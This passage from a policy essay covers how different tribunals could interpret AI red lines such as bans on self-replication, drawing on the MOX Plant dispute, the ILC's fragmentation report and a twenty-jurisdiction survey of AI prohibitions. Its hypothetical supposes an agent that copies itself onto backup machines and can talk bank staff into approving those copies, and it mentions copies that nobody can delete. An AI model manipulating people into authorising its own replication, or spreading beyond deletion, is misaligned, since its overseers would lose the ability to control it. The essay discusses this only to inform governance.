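Tribunals could disagree in much the same way about a ban on self-replication. One might accept a company's general instructions to its system as "explicit human authorisation", while another might require a person to have approved the particular copy.

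### The MOX Plant dispute

Sellafield, a British nuclear site on the Irish Sea, had a plant that made mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from recycled nuclear material. Ireland feared radioactive pollution and took Britain to several tribunals, then became a defendant itself:

| Body | Question | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tribunal under a treaty on the North-East Atlantic | Must Britain release more information about the plant? | Ireland lost in 2003 |
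| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | Should the plant stop while the main case is pending? | In 2001 it ordered the two states to cooperate but did not stop the plant |
| Arbitrators under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | Did Britain break its duties to protect the sea? | No ruling |
| European Court of Justice | Could Ireland bring that case at all? | It ruled against Ireland in 2006 |

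Britain told the arbitrators that European Community law affected their power to hear the case. They suspended the case in June 2003, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration (2003), which administered the proceedings. The European Commission had asked Ireland to stop the proceedings, and edie, an environmental news site, reports that the Commission sued when Ireland refused. Ireland then asked the arbitrators to wait for the European judges to rule.

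The rule that defeated Ireland forbids EU member states from taking disputes about the EU's founding treaty anywhere except the forums the treaty provides. Lawyers and judges had barely noticed it for fifty years, according to *Freedom of member states to bring disputes before another court or tribunal* (2006). The arbitrators closed the main case in June 2008, more than six years after Ireland brought it, and nobody had ruled on whether the plant's discharges were lawful.

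In its 2001 order, the Tribunal for the Law of the Sea also pointed out that similar words in different treaties can have different meanings, because each treaty has its own purpose and history. If states put the same ban on self-replication into a security treaty and a trade agreement, two tribunals could read it differently without either making a mistake.

### The 2006 report on fragmentation

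The International Law Commission studied fragmentation from 2002 to 2006. Koskenniemi (2006), who chaired its study group, wrote the main report. The group also drew up 42 conclusions, which the Commission commended to the General Assembly, according to the United Nations. These conclusions mostly explain how to reconcile different rules:

- Interpreters should, as far as possible, read rules on the same subject as compatible.
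- A special rule generally prevails over a general one.
- Between the same parties, a later treaty on the same subject generally prevails over an earlier one.
- Obligations under the UN Charter prevail over other treaties. Peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, prevail over any treaty.
- States making a treaty that may conflict with others should specify which prevails.

The study group left aside which court should decide, so its conclusions can help a judge choose between two texts but don't help much when two judges read the same text differently, as in the dispute over control. The last conclusion is the most useful for AI negotiators because they can follow it before any dispute arises.

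### Who could interpret an AI red line today

| Body | What it could interpret | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | Treaties and customary law, if states or a UN body bring a question | The parties to a dispute; nobody, for an advisory opinion |
| UN human rights committees | Their own treaties | Nobody, though courts may give their views weight |
| Parties to the Council of Europe's AI convention | That convention, through recommendations | Nobody, unless the parties agree on a reading |
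| EU AI Office | The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models | Those developers, unless EU judges disagree |
| National authorities | Bans in the AI Act or national law | Companies they supervise, unless a court disagrees |
| National courts | Any law that applies in their country | The parties and, in many countries, lower courts |
| Safety institutes | No legal text, but they can test whether a model does what a ban describes | Nobody |
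| Private auditors | Audit standards and a client's own policies | Nobody, except under a contract |

The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, but it does not specifically address loss of control or weapons of mass destruction. It also leaves each party to assess whether to ban particular uses.

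For that August 2026 survey, five researchers spent June and July looking for rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. They worked from the original texts, asked outside experts to check their findings, and recorded where they found nothing. They excluded court rulings, voluntary company commitments, and defence and national security rules. The survey therefore covers civilian rules as written and does not measure their enforcement.

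The researchers identified 144 bodies with some role in AI governance. Fewer than half had full enforcement powers, and only nine were dedicated AI regulators. The EU's AI Office was the only body that could both evaluate models and act on the results. Elsewhere, one body may test a system while another, without technical staff, decides whether the system broke a ban.

### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

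The survey counts 127 prohibitions. Ninety restrict a use of AI, 24 restrict what a system can do, and 13 forbid a particular harmful result. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, but only a fifth of the bans on capabilities are. Most of the capability bans come from the United Arab Emirates, Australia and India. None of the prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect, and 56% don't address how to detect a breach.

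The researchers compared these prohibitions with the subjects identified at the Athens Roundtable, an international meeting, as needing red lines. National bans most often concern manipulation, children's safety and human rights. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking or AI control of critical infrastructure. There are more bans on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of them are Emirati.

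Even on loss of control, governments describe the danger differently:

- Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people.
- The Australian state of New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and a switch that stops a system immediately.
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions.
- The EU's code of practice commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

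Exact thresholds can also differ between jurisdictions. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, while South Korea sets its threshold at 10^26 and adds two further conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall outside South Korea's category but face the EU's strictest duties, unless its developer successfully contested the presumption.

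### A developer between two regulators

Suppose States A and B both adopt the example clause. A developer in State A sells a bank in State B an agent that keeps the bank's computers running. When a server fails, the agent installs itself on a backup machine and continues working.

State A's AI regulator holds that the authorising human must work for the developer, because the developer knows what the system can do. That employee must also know where the copy will run. State B's banking regulator holds that the human must work for the bank, because the bank owns the machines. It also forbids the bank from telling outsiders where its backup machines are.

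One night a server fails. If a bank engineer approves the copy, the developer breaks the ban in State A. If the developer's employee approves it alone, the developer breaks the ban in State B. If both approve, the developer's employee still can't learn the location, so the approval is invalid in State A. If nobody approves, the bank can't make payments until morning.

The developer could get an advance ruling from State B, but this would not protect it at home. It could also sue in State B first and hope that a favourable judgment would persuade State A's courts. The two regulators would probably also have different evidence. State A's safety institute might have shown that the agent can talk bank staff into approving copies, while State B's regulator has a private audit that found the bank's access controls in order.

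The survey describes a disagreement in earlier research about what companies do when rules differ. One view is that they can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. Another is that some safety measures are built into the model, so the strictest important market sets the standard for all. An approval step is fairly easy to vary by country, but no version of it would satisfy both states here, so the developer would probably have to switch the function off.

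### Ways to make the readings agree

The most complete remedy is to send every question of interpretation to one court, as national judges in the EU do with preliminary references. If State A and State B both belonged to such a system, one ruling could settle who must authorise the copy. In 1999 and 2000, two successive presidents of the International Court of Justice suggested that international tribunals ask the Court for advisory opinions through UN bodies, but states did not adopt the idea. The EU's system depends partly on the Commission, which can sue a state that takes a dispute to another tribunal, as it sued Ireland. Even in the EU, a dispute must reach a judge before the court can settle the question.

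Courts can also defer to each other. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice gave great weight to the ICTY's findings about the crimes but decided the law of state responsibility itself. Courts hearing AI cases could similarly accept a safety institute's measurements without accepting its view of what "replicate" means. But deference leaves a question unresolved if the other body never decides it. The MOX arbitrators deferred to European judges who were deciding a different question, so Ireland's complaint about pollution went unanswered.

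States A and B could instead agree on a joint interpretation, for example that a bank employee may approve a copy if the developer has approved the type of destination in advance. This would be quick if both governments wanted it, but neither could impose it on the other. Their banking regulator and AI regulator would probably have to negotiate too, since each has authority over only part of the problem. A group of willing states could also accept a shared appeal body, as some WTO members did with their interim arrangement.

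A lead body avoids the need for agreement in every case. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act made some providers report serious incidents directly to the AI Office instead of through member states. But everyone may inherit the lead body's mistakes or sympathies. Under EU data protection law, Ireland leads supervision of many American technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million. Other national authorities objected, the EU's data protection board overruled Ireland on several points in 2021, and the final fine was €225 million. A lead body therefore works better if others can challenge its decisions.

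### Why disagreement may help

Some lawyers think competing interpreters improve the law. Jonathan Charney, an American law professor, compared how international tribunals had treated several basic doctrines and argued in 1998 that their views were mostly coherent and that having several tribunals allowed some experimentation. The dispute over control partly supports him. The Tadić judges made the International Court of Justice defend its test, and in its 2007 judgment the Court separated two questions that the earlier rulings had treated as one.

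Having several interpreters also makes it harder for one company or government to control a red line's meaning. If a regulator accepted a claim by the largest developer it oversees that passing instructions to another model never counts as replication, a court abroad could still disagree.

Letting states try out different readings does little harm on a question such as how to treat an old standing permission. It is much riskier for AI copies that nobody can delete, because one lenient state may be enough to let them spread. A developer that sells everywhere has to consider the strictest reading, but one that wants more freedom can move to the state with the loosest reading, and its system can still reach computers in all the other states.
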